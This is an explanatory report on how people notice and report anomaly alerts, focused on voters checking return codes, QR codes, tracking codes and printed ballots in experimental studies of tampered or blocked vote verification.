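# How people respond to anomaly alerts from automated systems

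## What an anomaly alert asks a person to do

An anomaly alert is any sign from an automated system that something may be wrong and that a person should check or act. Examples include a fire panel sounding, a web browser blocking a suspicious page, and a hospital's prescribing software warning that two drugs on an order interact badly. AI agents now produce alerts too, when they stop to ask permission for their next action or when a second program flags what they have done. In each case, the system detects a possible problem and a person has to respond. Research on how people respond is spread across industrial safety, medicine, computer security and internet voting. The voting experiments are especially useful because the experimenters can make a check fail on purpose and see what voters do.

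For *Towards Improving the Efficacy of Code-Based Verification in Internet Voting*, Kulyk, Volkamer and colleagues designed a polling sheet for a mock German parliamentary election, with a four-digit code beside each option. The code is 1780 for the SPD (the Social Democrats) and 4592 for spoiling the ballot. Suppose a voter at home chooses the SPD on the election website, which should then display 1780 but displays 4592 instead. What must she do?

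The instruction on the sheet is to contact support immediately. Before doing that, the voter has to look at the code and compare it with the right line on the paper. If they differ, she has to realise that the election servers may have received a spoiled ballot instead of her vote, and stop a task she has nearly finished. Then she has to contact the election office without using the computer, which may have changed her vote, or a phone number it displays.

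### Alarms, discrepancies and missing signals

Her wrong code is a verification failure, meaning a check whose result is wrong or missing. It makes different demands on a person than a fire alarm, which interrupts whatever they are doing by sounding, flashing or blocking the way. Many warnings are weaker, such as a notice in the corner of a screen. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, cites earlier work on phishing in which users were far more likely to heed a warning that interrupted their work than one that let them carry on.

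A discrepancy does not interrupt anyone. The voter's screen shows 4592 in the same type that 1780 would have appeared in, so she is alerted only if she compares the screen with the paper. Bernhard and colleagues class the failure to compare them as a post-completion error, a slip that people make after they have reached the main goal of a task, such as leaving the original on the glass of a photocopier. The voter came to vote, and she has already picked her party when the time comes to compare the numbers.

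An expected signal that never arrives is even harder to notice, because a person has to know that it was due and roughly when. Norway's internet voting system texted codes to voters after they had voted, so if an attacker had blocked the message, the only sign to the voter would have been the missing text. An attacker can also put a false reassurance in place of the missing signal. In an experiment reported in *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert* (Hilt, Mack and colleagues, 2026), some participants reached a final page that lacked the material they needed for their check and instead showed a green tick and a message that their vote had already been successfully checked for them. Someone who has never used the system has little reason to find that strange.

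### From noticing to reaching someone

Before a signal can lead to a remedy, a person must notice it, interpret it, decide what to do, do it, and reach someone who can act. Each step can fail on its own. In one condition of their experiment, Kulyk and colleagues changed the website's instructions to say that a voter's code could be anywhere on the sheet. A voter who saw 4592 and followed that instruction would find 4592 beside "Spoil ballot" and could reasonably conclude that all was well. She would have looked at the code and compared it with the sheet, but misinterpreted the match.

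Much of this chain corresponds to the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed for warnings such as product labels and safety signs. Mayhorn and Wogalter summarise the model in *Preface to the Special Issue*. A source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The receiver's attention has to switch to the warning and stay there. Comprehension and memory come next, followed by beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and possibly behaviour. Processing can stop at any of these stages. The receiver's own characteristics and the surroundings (poor lighting, other text on the label, other people nearby) also affect the process.

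Noticing corresponds to the two attention stages, and interpreting mostly to comprehension. Deciding draws on beliefs and motivation, and acting is the behaviour at the end. But the model fits less well at its beginning and end. C-HIP begins with a message that somebody sends, whereas a missing code is the absence of a message. Bernhard and colleagues accordingly apply the model to the signs and spoken reminders that urge voters to check their ballots, which are warnings in the ordinary sense. C-HIP ends with what the receiver does, which suits a label on a bottle of bleach because anyone who puts on gloves is safe. A voter who abandons a suspicious session has protected at most her own vote. The same attack may be running on thousands of other computers, and officials can respond only if someone tells them.

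Hilt and colleagues measure detecting and reporting separately. The detection rate is the share of people exposed to an anomaly who notice it. The reporting rate is the share who tell someone able to act. This can be a share of everyone exposed or only of those who noticed, so the base needs to be stated. If 100 voters encounter a wrong code, 60 notice it and 30 of those report it, the reporting rate is 30% of everyone exposed but 50% of those who noticed.

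### Three ways to check a vote

In electronic voting, voters have to check for themselves that their votes were registered correctly. Malicious software on a voter's computer could change the vote before it is sent, and because the ballot is secret, only the voter knows what the vote should have been. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting (2022) therefore requires that voters receive proof that the trustworthy part of the system registered the vote as they entered it.

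The Swiss system gives that proof with return codes. After a vote, the voting system displays codes, which the voter compares with codes received by post. *Individual Verifiability with Return Codes* (Thürwächter, Volkamer and Kulyk, 2022) describes the procedure.

1. The voter receives a sheet by post. It carries an initialisation code, a return code for every voting option, a confirmation code and a finalisation code. Every voter's codes are different.
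2. She opens the election website, types in the initialisation code and selects an option.
3. The website displays a return code, and she compares it with the one beside her option on the sheet.
4. If they match, she types in the confirmation code. If they do not, she should stop and contact her canton.
5. The website displays a finalisation code, which she compares with the one on the sheet. Only when this matches too can she be sure that the system has stored her vote as she intended.

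The comparison is useful because the voter's computer has no copy of the codes on the paper. Several independent servers generate the return code together, and only if they agree on the content of the vote they received. *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, by Hilt, Mack and colleagues, explains that one honest server is enough to prevent a code from being generated for a choice the servers did not receive. So a computer that swaps an SPD vote for a spoiled ballot gets back 4592, the code for a spoiled ballot, and cannot work out 1780, the code for the SPD. It can display 4592, a made-up number or no code at all. The scheme depends on honest printing and an honest postal service, since an attacker with a copy of the sheet could display the right code whatever vote the computer had sent.

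The basic return-code method ends at the third step. Switzerland added the confirmation and finalisation codes so that a voter who sees a wrong return code can withhold her confirmation and vote on paper instead, if that option is still open to her. However, a voter who forgets to confirm loses her vote, and an attacker who only wants to get rid of votes can block the confirmation. Kulyk and colleagues point out that blocking confirmations leaves a trace, because the system lists the votes as attempted but unconfirmed, and a large number of them could attract attention in an audit.

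The names of the codes are confusing because they vary between sources. Kulyk and colleagues call the return code a "verification code", while Thürwächter and colleagues call it a "check code". The *Glossar* (2025) that the Canton of Basel-Stadt shares with four other cantons uses "verification codes" for the check codes, the confirmation code and the finalisation code together.

Fifteen cantons have offered internet voting to part of their electorate since 2004, according to the Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting* page. Voters in five of them (Neuchâtel, Lucerne, St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau) could use it in the vote of 29 November 2026, according to cash.ch's *Bei E-Voting wollen Post und Swisscom künftig zusammenarbeiten*. Basel-Stadt has suspended its trials until the end of 2026. The canton could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in March because of irregularities in how it handled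 PIN-protected USB sticks, according to PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026). Those voters could all have seen the right return codes, because the codes check only the path from the voter to the electronic ballot box. Other checks have to cover the count.

Cast-then-audit works without codes on paper. The voter casts her vote on one device, usually a computer, which then displays a QR code. She scans it with a second device, such as a phone, which retrieves the stored ballot and shows it to her in readable form. In the Estonian version, the QR code contains the random number the computer used to encrypt the vote, which lets the phone work out which candidate the vote is for. The voter compares the result with what she remembers choosing. To show her a false ballot, an attacker has to control both devices. Germany used this method in its 2023 social insurance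 elections, which had more than 22 million eligible voters (Hilt et al., 2026).

A growing number of American jurisdictions have all voters at polling stations use ballot-marking devices. The voter makes her selections on a touch screen, the machine prints a paper ballot, and she carries it to a scanner that counts it. Before scanning the ballot, she is meant to read it to check that it matches her selections. If malicious software prints the wrong name, a later audit will not reveal it, because auditors treat the paper as the true record.

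Bernhard and colleagues calculate how much depends on voters catching misprinted ballots. If a contest has a 1% margin and each polling place has 1,000 voters, with the leader ten votes ahead at each, switching five ballots per polling place from the leader to the runner-up erases the lead. If voters catch and correct 20% of misprints, the attacker has to misprint an average of 6.25 ballots per polling place for five to survive. Poll workers there hear an average of 1.25 complaints, which probably looks like ordinary voter error. If voters catch 80%, the attacker needs 25 misprints, and 20 people complain.

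### Tampering with the vote and removing the check

Researchers who stage attacks on these checks mostly use two kinds. Vote tampering changes the vote, so a check would show the voter a discrepancy, such as the code 4592, a stranger's name on the phone or a misprint on the paper. Verification prevention removes the check and tells the voter that all is well, as with the green tick. The attacker may have changed or deleted the vote here too, but the voter can only notice that the check is missing, and experiments have found that voters miss this far more often than a discrepancy.

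The Swiss confirmation step complicates verification prevention, because an altered vote does not count until the voter enters her confirmation code. The attacker therefore has to hide the return code and still obtain the confirmation code. In a study of complaints, Hilt and colleagues simulated a page that does this. It displayed the party the voter had chosen, with a message that the system had checked the return code for her, and prompted her for the confirmation code in the usual place. Its "File Complaint" button led to the attacker, so a voter facing such a page needs an independent channel, a way to report or confirm a problem without going through the suspect system. Verification prevention is harder with a ballot-marking device, since the voter must have the paper in her hand to get it to the scanner.

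### How often an alert is right

The voter with 4592 on her screen has good reason for alarm, but many people who receive an alert do not. Whether they should act depends partly on how often such alerts turn out to be true. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research, sorts the possibilities into four outcomes.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Hit | Miss |
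| Nothing is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that do. A designer can usually lower the threshold for an alert and get more hits, at the cost of more false alarms. Neither rate, however, answers the question that the person in front of the alert has, which is how likely it is that something is wrong now that the alert has come. That probability is the positive predictive value. It depends also on the base rate, the share of all cases in which something is wrong:

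positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If a fault occurs in 1 case in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 cases are faulty. A detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 99 of them, but it also raises false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 sound cases. A person who works through all 5,094 alerts will find 99 real faults. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are real faults, is 99 ÷ 5,094, or about 1.9%.

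People easily confuse the 5% false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false, which here is 98%. A better hit rate would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 100 faults would still have a positive predictive value of only 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that value to about 17%. If one case in ten had a fault, the original detector's positive predictive value would be 69%. The value is low mainly because the fault is rare, as are most of the things people install alarms for.

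Of the 94,906 cases in which the same detector gives no alert, only one is faulty. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. In this example, reliance is almost always justified and compliance almost always turns up nothing, although a person may still be right to comply if a missed fault would do enough harm. Frequent false alarms can also make people less ready to respond.

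Like automated detectors, people who compare codes sometimes raise false alarms. When Kulyk and colleagues had 47 participants vote without any manipulation, one mistook a correct return code for a wrong one. One error is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but suppose that 1 voter in 47 made that mistake in a real election in which an attacker had altered 1 vote in 1,000. Even if every voter with an altered vote noticed and telephoned, the election office would receive about 21 mistaken calls for each correct one.

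## Whether people notice a failed check

The opposite mistake, passing over a code that really is wrong, can happen in two ways. A voter may never compare the code with the paper, or she may compare them and overlook the difference. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argued that researchers had been lumping these faults together, and proposed measuring each one:

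detection rate = share of people who look × share of those who look and then notice

If people don't look, election officials can remind them to, or rearrange the polling place so that they have time. Reminders achieve little when people look and still miss the error, and then something about the task has to change.

### Misprinted ballots in a mock polling place

In 2019 Bernhard and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used touch-screen voting machines that they had modified to work as ballot-marking devices that misprinted votes. The 241 participants, most of them library visitors, believed they were trying out a new type of voting machine. They voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 midterm ballot. The machine's review screen listed their choices correctly, but the printout had an error in one randomly chosen race. It showed a different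 candidate, left out the voter's choice, or filled in a race the voter had left blank.

An observer noted which participants looked at the printout for at least two seconds, participants said in an exit survey whether they had noticed anything odd about the ballot, and staff recorded who told a poll worker about the error. Three groups, 91 people in all, voted without any encouragement to check the printout. The other groups each got some form of help.

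| Help given | People | Looked at printout | Noted error in survey | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 13% | 6.7% |
| Spoken statement after printing | 25 | 92% | 16% | 16% |
| Spoken question after printing | 31 | 39% | 19% | 13% |
| Written slate, plus the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
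| Written slate, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 71% | 86% |

All percentages are shares of everyone exposed, here everyone who voted. Without help, 6 of 91 voters told someone that the machine had misprinted their ballot.

The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to the scanner beneath it never noticed it. A reminder at check-in did no better, perhaps because voters had to get through the whole ballot before they could act on it. Poll workers had more success when they spoke to voters who were already holding the printout. They told one group that the paper was the official record of the vote, and asked voters in another whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. Across these two groups, 8 of 56 people reported the error. Bernhard and colleagues count this as an improvement, although the difference between 8 in 56 and 6 in 91 could easily be chance.

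The large effect came from the slate, a written list of candidates that participants had to vote for and could carry with them. Of the 26 people who followed the list exactly, 73% noticed the error. Eight others ignored the list and voted as they liked, and only one of them noticed. Those eight could not use the list to check their ballots, because it did not match their choices. They may also have been less careful in general. Bernhard and colleagues caution that the list was random and mixed the parties, so some participants may have checked closely because the instructions were unfamiliar. A list of a voter's own preferences, which nobody in the experiment used, might work less well.

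People noticed errors more often in the first five races on the ballot, which were prominent ones such as governor and US senator. In the groups without help, 5 of the 37 people with an error in one of those races mentioned it in the survey, compared with 2 of the 54 with an error in a later race. An attacker who changes a minor contest is therefore even less likely to be noticed than the average rates imply.

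People who said they had voted before also seemed more likely to catch the error (19%) than those who had not (4%). But the 4% is one person out of 25, and Bernhard and colleagues did not show that the difference was statistically significant. Age, education, ethnicity and gender made no difference.

Few participants looked at their printed ballots. Some apparently thought they had finished voting at the touch screen, and one was surprised to be handed any paper. Others said they had checked the review screen and trusted the printout to match it. Even among the twelve people who wrote that they were glad of the paper trail or would only be comfortable voting on paper, nine missed the error on their ballots.

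### Near-perfect checkers

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore ran a similar mock election in Houston with 108 people. Every participant received a slate and kept it throughout. Some also got reminders to check, on the screen and from the experimenter, before voting and again after printing. The rest heard nothing about checking. The machine printed each ballot with one or more votes altered.

Only 25 of the 108 examined the printout. The reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. People were also less likely to examine longer ballots, with 33% examining a ballot of 5 contests and 14% one of 40. Of the 25 who looked, 19 (76%) found at least one altered vote. The overall detection rate was 17.6%, and most of those who missed the changes had not looked at the printout.

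A second experiment required participants to check their ballots. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people before they voted to find any difference between the printout and their votes. After printing, the participants had to mark the errors on the ballot, again with the slate in hand. Across 1,440 contests, they made four mistakes: three missed alterations and one false alarm.

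The headline accuracy of 99.8% slightly overstates how well participants caught errors, because most contests on the ballots were correct. With the participants spread evenly over the conditions, the experimenters altered about 224 of the 1,440 contests, so someone who flagged nothing would still have been right about 84% of the time. The hit rate is more informative. Participants missed three of the altered contests, a hit rate of nearly 99%, which is still excellent, and they had no special training.

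This result is compatible with that of Bernhard and colleagues, who measured what people do when they think they are just voting. Kortum and colleagues measured what people can do when they know there may be an error, have the right answers on paper and take their time.

It would be wrong to conclude, though, that the only problem is getting voters to look. When poll workers in Ann Arbor told voters that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 looked at it and 4 noticed the error. Those people were looking and not seeing. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore's figure of 76% comes from people who had a slate, and most of whom had chosen to look after repeated reminders. The Ann Arbor data fit theirs quite well once the slate is taken into account. In the two Ann Arbor groups with a slate, 33 people looked at the printout and 23 told a poll worker, or about 70%. In the three groups with no help,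 36 looked and 6 told a poll worker, or about 17%. (Both figures assume that everyone who reported the error had been seen looking.)

A voter with a slate can check her ballot by comparing two lists. Without one, she has to remember what she chose in 13 races, including some she may barely have thought about. She will probably notice an error in the race for governor, but a changed name in a minor race can look just as plausible as the right one.

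Looking at a ballot can also mean anything from a glance to a careful check. The observer in Ann Arbor counted anyone who looked for at least two seconds, whereas the Houston participants whom Kortum and colleagues told to find errors spent an average of 57 seconds on 5 contests and 226 seconds on 40. Linear interpolation gives about 95 seconds for a ballot of 13 contests. In Ann Arbor, people who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, including the walk to the scanner. The others took an average of 43 seconds, which is too short for a check like the one in Houston.

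### Wrong signals in internet voting

A return code makes the comparison easier because the voter checks only one short code against her sheet. Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing "Challenge-Based" and "Code-Based" Internet Voting Verification Implementations*, asked 30 people to vote for the SPD and check their vote with return codes. The system changed the vote to the FDP (the Free Democrats) and displayed the FDP's code, and all 30 people noticed.

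Another 31 people used the challenge method, in which the computer encrypts the vote before the voter decides whether to cast it or test it. If she tests it, an app on her phone shows what the computer encrypted. She must then discard that vote and start again, so that nobody can use the test as proof of how she voted. The method works because the computer cannot predict which votes she will test.

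With this method, 24 of the 31 people caught the change. Of the other seven, one gave up without trying, and six scanned the first of two QR codes but did not know how to continue. About half of those who failed believed they had checked their vote successfully. This kind of failure is serious because people who think they have finished a check have no reason to try again.

In 2021 Marky and colleagues compared several ways for voters to check their votes in *Investigating Usability and User Experience of Individually Verifiable Internet Voting Schemes*. A table in *Systematic User Evaluation of a Second Device based cast-as-intended Verifiability Approach*, by Hilt, Berens and colleagues, gives the detection rates for a changed vote as 100% with return codes, 64% with a second device and 28% with the challenge method. Marky and colleagues also tested tracking codes, which let a voter look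 up her own vote in a published list. *Design and Evaluation of Verifiable Voting Systems Based on Tracking Code Verification*, by Nissen, Kulyk and colleagues, reports that 84% noticed the change with these codes.

Return codes lead fairly consistently, but the order of the methods below them is less certain. *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol* (Hilt, Sein and colleagues, 2023) describes the same comparison as placing the challenge method second. It also points out a flaw in the comparison's design, which required participants to report suspected manipulation through the system they suspected.

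### Missing signals

All these voters had something wrong in front of them. A voter whose signal never arrives has nothing to compare.

Gjøsteen and Lund (2016), in *An experiment on the security of the Norwegian electronic voting protocol*, used an experiment to derive upper and lower bounds on how often voters would detect an attack through Norway's text-message codes. They wanted these bounds because an election authority can treat a lack of complaints as statistical evidence that nobody attacked the election only if it knows how often voters would have noticed an attack. If one affected voter in ten notices and complains, independently of the others, the chance that 50 altered votes produce no complaint is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. If only one in a hundred does so, the chance is about 60%, and a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that no attack occurred.

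Hilt, Berens and colleagues compared a wrong signal with a missing one, using a cast-then-audit voting system from the German company Polyas. First, 133 people voted and checked their votes with a second device. Two weeks later, 79 of them voted again. The system changed 42 people's votes from the CDU (the Christian Democrats) to the SPD (the Social Democrats), and 40 of them noticed (95%, though the paper prints 96%). The other 37 could not check their votes because the final page had no QR code, and nine of them noticed (24%).

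The conditions made noticing easier, because the invitation letter urged people to verify and everyone in the second phase had successfully done so before. That may be why 95% caught the changed vote, against 64% in Marky and colleagues' test of the same approach. But the researchers had told participants that the second phase would use a redesigned system. Someone who saw no QR code could have thought this was part of the redesign, so the 24% may be too low for an election where voters expect the usual page.

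People seem more likely to notice a missing return code than a missing QR code. According to a table compiled by Hilt and colleagues, 43% of participants in one earlier German experiment with improved instructions and 71% in another noticed that the check was missing. They suggest that a voter with a sheet of codes expects to get one back as part of voting. Someone who uses a second device has already cast her vote by the time the QR code appears, and the check is optional.

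Nissen and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, this time on voting with tracking codes. Each voter receives a code before voting. After the election, the authority publishes every vote with its code, and voters look up their own code to check the vote beside it. Of the 306 participants, 181 used a system that worked properly and 125 faced one of three attacks. In the first, the voter's code appeared next to the wrong candidate. In the second, the code was missing from the list. In the third, the voter received no code and the website never mentioned checking. Voters in this third group could have learned that something was missing only from the instruction letter, which participants had downloaded beforehand.

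| Attack | People | Reported through the link in the letter | Mentioned a problem before debriefing | Said after debriefing that they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vote beside the code | 50 | 68% | 58% | 96% |
| Code missing from the list | 50 | 44% | 64% | 76% |
| Whole checking process removed | 25 | 0% | 0% | 64% |

The second row complicates the contrast between wrong and missing signals. A missing code is also an absence, yet many participants noticed it because they were searching the list for that code. In the third attack, nothing prompted a search, and none of the 25 participants noticed in time. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and Nissen and colleagues recruited this group eight months after the groups that faced the other two attacks. The gap is still too large for either sampling error or the later recruitment to explain.

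### What counts as noticing

The last column of that table shows why self-reports can be unreliable. None of the 25 people who faced the third attack had reported it or mentioned it in the survey, but after the researchers explained what they had done, 16 said they had noticed it. Some may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but most more likely said so because they were embarrassed at having missed it. The detection rate for all 125 people is 45%, 49% or 82%, depending on the column.

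Nissen and colleagues use the first column as their main measure of detection. It is what this report calls a reporting rate, as a share of everyone exposed. Hilt, Berens and colleagues counted a participant as having noticed if she either reported the manipulation or described it in the survey, which includes more people. Bernhard and colleagues counted survey answers and reports to poll workers separately. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore's 76% is a share of only those who looked. Comparing these percentages directly would therefore be misleading, but the contrast between wrong and missing signals holds within individual studies, which count both in the same way.

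The instructions participants receive matter at least as much as how detections are counted. Kulyk, Henzel and colleagues told their participants to verify, so their result of 30 out of 30 measures whether people can use return codes. Nissen and colleagues took participants to the results page after voting and told them they could verify there, except in the group whose checking process had been removed. Hilt, Berens and colleagues invited back only people who had already verified once. All three studies largely removed the first of the two faults, the failure to look, before measuring. The best estimate of how much this can inflate a result comes from Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, who varied the reminders within one experiment and found that the share who looked ranged from 2% to 44%.

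Experimenters also usually tell participants whom to vote for, to keep their real preferences secret. This may make participants care less about the vote and so check it less carefully. But the written instructions also give them a list to check their votes against, which few voters at home will have.

### How many voters check in real elections

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore expected voters in real elections to check more often than their participants did, because the outcome would matter to them. Evidence from Estonia casts some doubt on this. Since 2013, internet voters there have been able to check their votes with a phone app within 30 minutes of voting. In the 2023 parliamentary election they checked 5.5% of internet votes, according to official statistics cited by Hilt, Sein and colleagues. An earlier figure was 4%. Lack of awareness explains only part of this, since 68.3% of internet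 voters surveyed after the 2023 election knew they could check.

If an attacker had changed votes at random in that election, and 95% of those who checked had noticed, as in the Polyas experiment, voters would have detected about 5% of the changed votes. A phone display clear enough for everyone who checked to notice would have added less than a third of a percentage point, while doubling the number of people who checked would have doubled the detection rate.

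Surveys elsewhere have found higher rates, but they rely on voters' own reports. Kulyk and colleagues cite a survey of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members used the challenge method in its elections. Only 31.4% of respondents reported verifying their votes, although they have a professional interest in cryptography. In surveys of voters who had used return codes in elections, between 70% and 90% said they had checked them. Return codes probably do get more people to check, because the code appears on the screen during voting and needs no second device. However, voters can click past the code without comparing it, and the tracking-code experiment showed that people can overstate how carefully they check.

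Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 Estonian internet voters to find out what they thought the check was for. Only two had ever tried it, and one of them failed because of scanning the QR code with the wrong app. Twelve connected the check with worries such as choosing the wrong candidate by mistake, a system error or a bad internet connection. Two mentioned tampering, without saying where it might happen. Nobody named the voter's own computer as a possible cause, although Estonia introduced the check to address that threat. Seven did not think it crucial that voters verify, and some said they trusted the state's digital services anyway. A voter who believes the check is there to catch her own misclicks can sensibly skip it if she remembers clicking on the right name.

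## Why people who notice a problem often do not report it

A voter who checks her vote and sees the wrong party may not report it if she thinks the check is meant to catch her own misclicks, because she assumes she clicked on that party. In several voting experiments, researchers could not tell whether voters who reported nothing had noticed the error. For *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert*, Hilt and colleagues measured noticing and reporting separately.

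### An election with its own reporting site

The researchers recruited participants in Germany through the online platform Clickworker, paid them €10 each and told them the study was about the usability of internet voting. The final sample was 437 people. Everyone voted twice using the Polyas system, first in a referendum and then in a party election, and followed a role card that named the option to choose. Checking each vote with a second device was optional. The researchers did not interfere with the referendum. In the party election, 217 people faced vote tampering, in which the checking website showed a ballot for a different party. The other 220 faced verification prevention, in which they saw a page with a green tick but no QR code.

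Each participant used one of three systems. The baseline copied the website and letters from the 2024 election of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science association. Its invitation letter did not explain how to check a vote or report a problem, but referred voters to a page of frequently asked questions. The improved system had a letter urging voters to check their votes, a checking website with a button for reporting problems, and a step-by-step guide. The third system was the improved one without the guide, with the reporting instructions in the letter instead.

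The guide is a single sheet with eight steps, one for each screen the voter will see. A notice at the top says that the guide and the letter take priority over anything she reads online. At the sixth step, she should see a QR code and report the problem immediately if she does not. At the eighth, she should also report immediately if the ballot is missing or wrong. The back of the sheet tells her not to report from the device she voted on, and lists an email address, a phone number and a QR code for the reporting website. The website is on a separate domain from the voting system and asks for a voter ID and a short description of the problem.

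### Detection and reporting rates

After the second vote, a survey asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and, if so, what. Two researchers counted participants as detecting the manipulation if their answer mentioned it, and as reporting it if they mentioned it in a message sent through the reporting website.

| System and attack | People | Detected | Reported (share of everyone exposed) | Reported (share of those who detected) |
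|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, vote tampering | 73 | 61.6% | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Baseline, verification prevention | 73 | 26.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Improved without guide, vote tampering | 73 | 76.7% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| Improved without guide, verification prevention | 77 | 41.6% | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| Improved with guide, vote tampering | 71 | 74.7% | 67.7% | 83.0% |
| Improved with guide, verification prevention | 70 | 70.0% | 58.6% | 81.6% |

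(The paper's diagram of the groups swaps the sizes of the two improved systems, but only the sizes above fit its percentages.)

The last column does not always equal the reporting rate divided by the detection rate, because the detection rate comes from survey answers and the reporting rate comes from the reports people sent. In the second row, two people sent a report, but only one of them had described the manipulation in the survey. Across all six groups, about ten people reported the manipulation without mentioning it in the survey, so the true detection rates are probably a little higher than the table shows.

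For vote tampering, the improved system with the guide raised detection from 61.6% to 74.7%, a difference that could be chance, and reporting from 8.2% to 67.7%. With the baseline system, 13.3% of the people who noticed the tampering reported it. At that rate, the increase in detection would have raised reporting only to about 10%. Nearly all of the gain in reporting therefore came from people who would have noticed the tampering anyway and now reported it.

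The guide made no significant difference in cases of vote tampering, where a wrong ballot is visible with or without instructions. In cases of verification prevention, however, it raised detection from 41.6% to 70.0% and reporting from 20.8% to 58.6%. A voter cannot notice that a QR code is missing unless she expects one, and she learns to expect one from the sixth step of the guide.

Failures to report compound the earlier failures to notice. If voters noticed about 5% of altered votes, as estimated above for Estonia in 2023, about 50 people would notice an attack that altered 1,000 votes. If they reported it at the baseline rate of 13.3%, the election office would receive about seven reports. If they reported it at the 83% rate of the group with the guide, the office would receive just over 40.

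### Reasons for keeping quiet

The survey also asked people who had noticed the manipulation why they had not reported it. Hilt and colleagues sorted most of the answers into four themes.

| Reason for not reporting | Baseline (45 people) | Improved without guide (44) | Improved with guide (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed their own mistake, a bug or the connection | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| Did not know that they could report, or how | 12 | 9 | 0 |
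| Thought it did not matter | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Thought they had already corrected it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 9 | 6 |

A security feature misled the nine people who thought they had corrected the problem. The checking website lets voters edit the displayed image of their stored ballot, so that nobody can sell a vote using a screenshot as proof. These participants saw the wrong party, changed the image and wrongly believed they had changed the vote.

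Of the 110 people who noticed the discrepancy but did not report it, 51 had found a harmless explanation, most often that they had made a mistake themselves. They misinterpreted the discrepancy before they got as far as deciding whether to report it. Blaming themselves is often reasonable. If 5 voters in 1,000 click on the wrong party and an attacker alters 1 vote in 1,000, voters' own mistakes account for five out of six wrong ballots.

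A voter should report an incorrect ballot even if she may have misclicked, because the election office can see a pattern that she cannot. Misclicks would be scattered across the parties, whereas an attacker who wants to change the result has to move votes in a particular direction. If only voters who are sure of an attack report errors, the office loses most of this evidence. The guide avoids this problem by asking voters to report any incorrect ballot, whatever the cause.

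Self-blame seems to depend on the instructions. In the baseline, 22 of the 64 people who detected a manipulation kept quiet because they had a harmless explanation, compared with 10 of 102 in the group with the guide. These shares, about a third and a tenth, are approximate because the table of reasons does not quite match the reporting rates. The rates imply that 57 people in the baseline noticed and kept quiet, while the table lists 45. The corresponding figures are 33 and 44 for the group without the guide, and 18 and 21 for the group with it. The drop in the number of people who did not know how to report, from 12 to none, is easier to trust because the guide addresses that problem directly.

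Hilt and colleagues suggest further reasons, such as getting sidetracked, finding it too much effort to report, or believing that a report would achieve nothing against a powerful attacker. These reasons are plausible, but they come from earlier work on why voters fail to check and are not among the four main themes in the participants' answers.

### How much the baseline exaggerates the silence

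The baseline had no report button, and participants could learn how to report only from the FAQ page, which just 50 of the 146 people in the baseline opened. Its 8.2% therefore partly reflects how hard the reporting instructions were to find. The figure is realistic in the sense that a real association ran an election with these materials, but it is weak evidence of what people do when they know whom to tell.

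Where that is obvious, most people who notice a problem report it. In the return-code experiment in *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, 150 people received printed voting materials by post and later saw a page that withheld their return code. Of the 67 who noticed, 64 tried to complain, although many of them first complained to the simulated attacker. That share is slightly inflated, because a complaint about the manipulation counted as a detection and the manipulated page had its own complaint button. The misprinted ballots in Ann Arbor showed a similar pattern. Among the voters there who had no help, seven mentioned the error in the survey and six told a poll worker, who was in the room with them.

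The position of the report button may also explain a difference within the 2026 experiment. Without the guide, 73% of those who detected vote tampering reported it, compared with 44% of those who detected verification prevention. Voters who saw the wrong ballot had the report button on the same page, while those with no QR code could not log in to the checking website and had to remember the button from the referendum or go back to their letter. With the guide, which gave both groups a next step, the shares were 83% for tampering and 82% for verification prevention. But Hilt and colleagues did not test the button separately, and a missing QR code is also easier to dismiss as a glitch than a vote for the wrong party.

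The button's wording probably explains little of the lack of reports, although they also worry that it put people off. "Report fraudulent activities" is a serious accusation, but that is their English translation. A footnote gives the German text on the button as "Probleme melden", which means "report problems".

Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply its rates to a real election:

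- Participants were being paid to complete tasks, so they may have checked their votes more often than ordinary voters would. They also had nothing at stake in the result, and some kept quiet because the anomaly seemed unimportant in a study.
- The second election followed directly after the first, when participants had just seen how the page with the QR code should look. Real voters may have to remember it for years.
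- The guide listed the very anomalies that the experimenters staged. Whether people would report a problem that is not on the list remains untested, and so does an attack that tells voters their printed guide is out of date.

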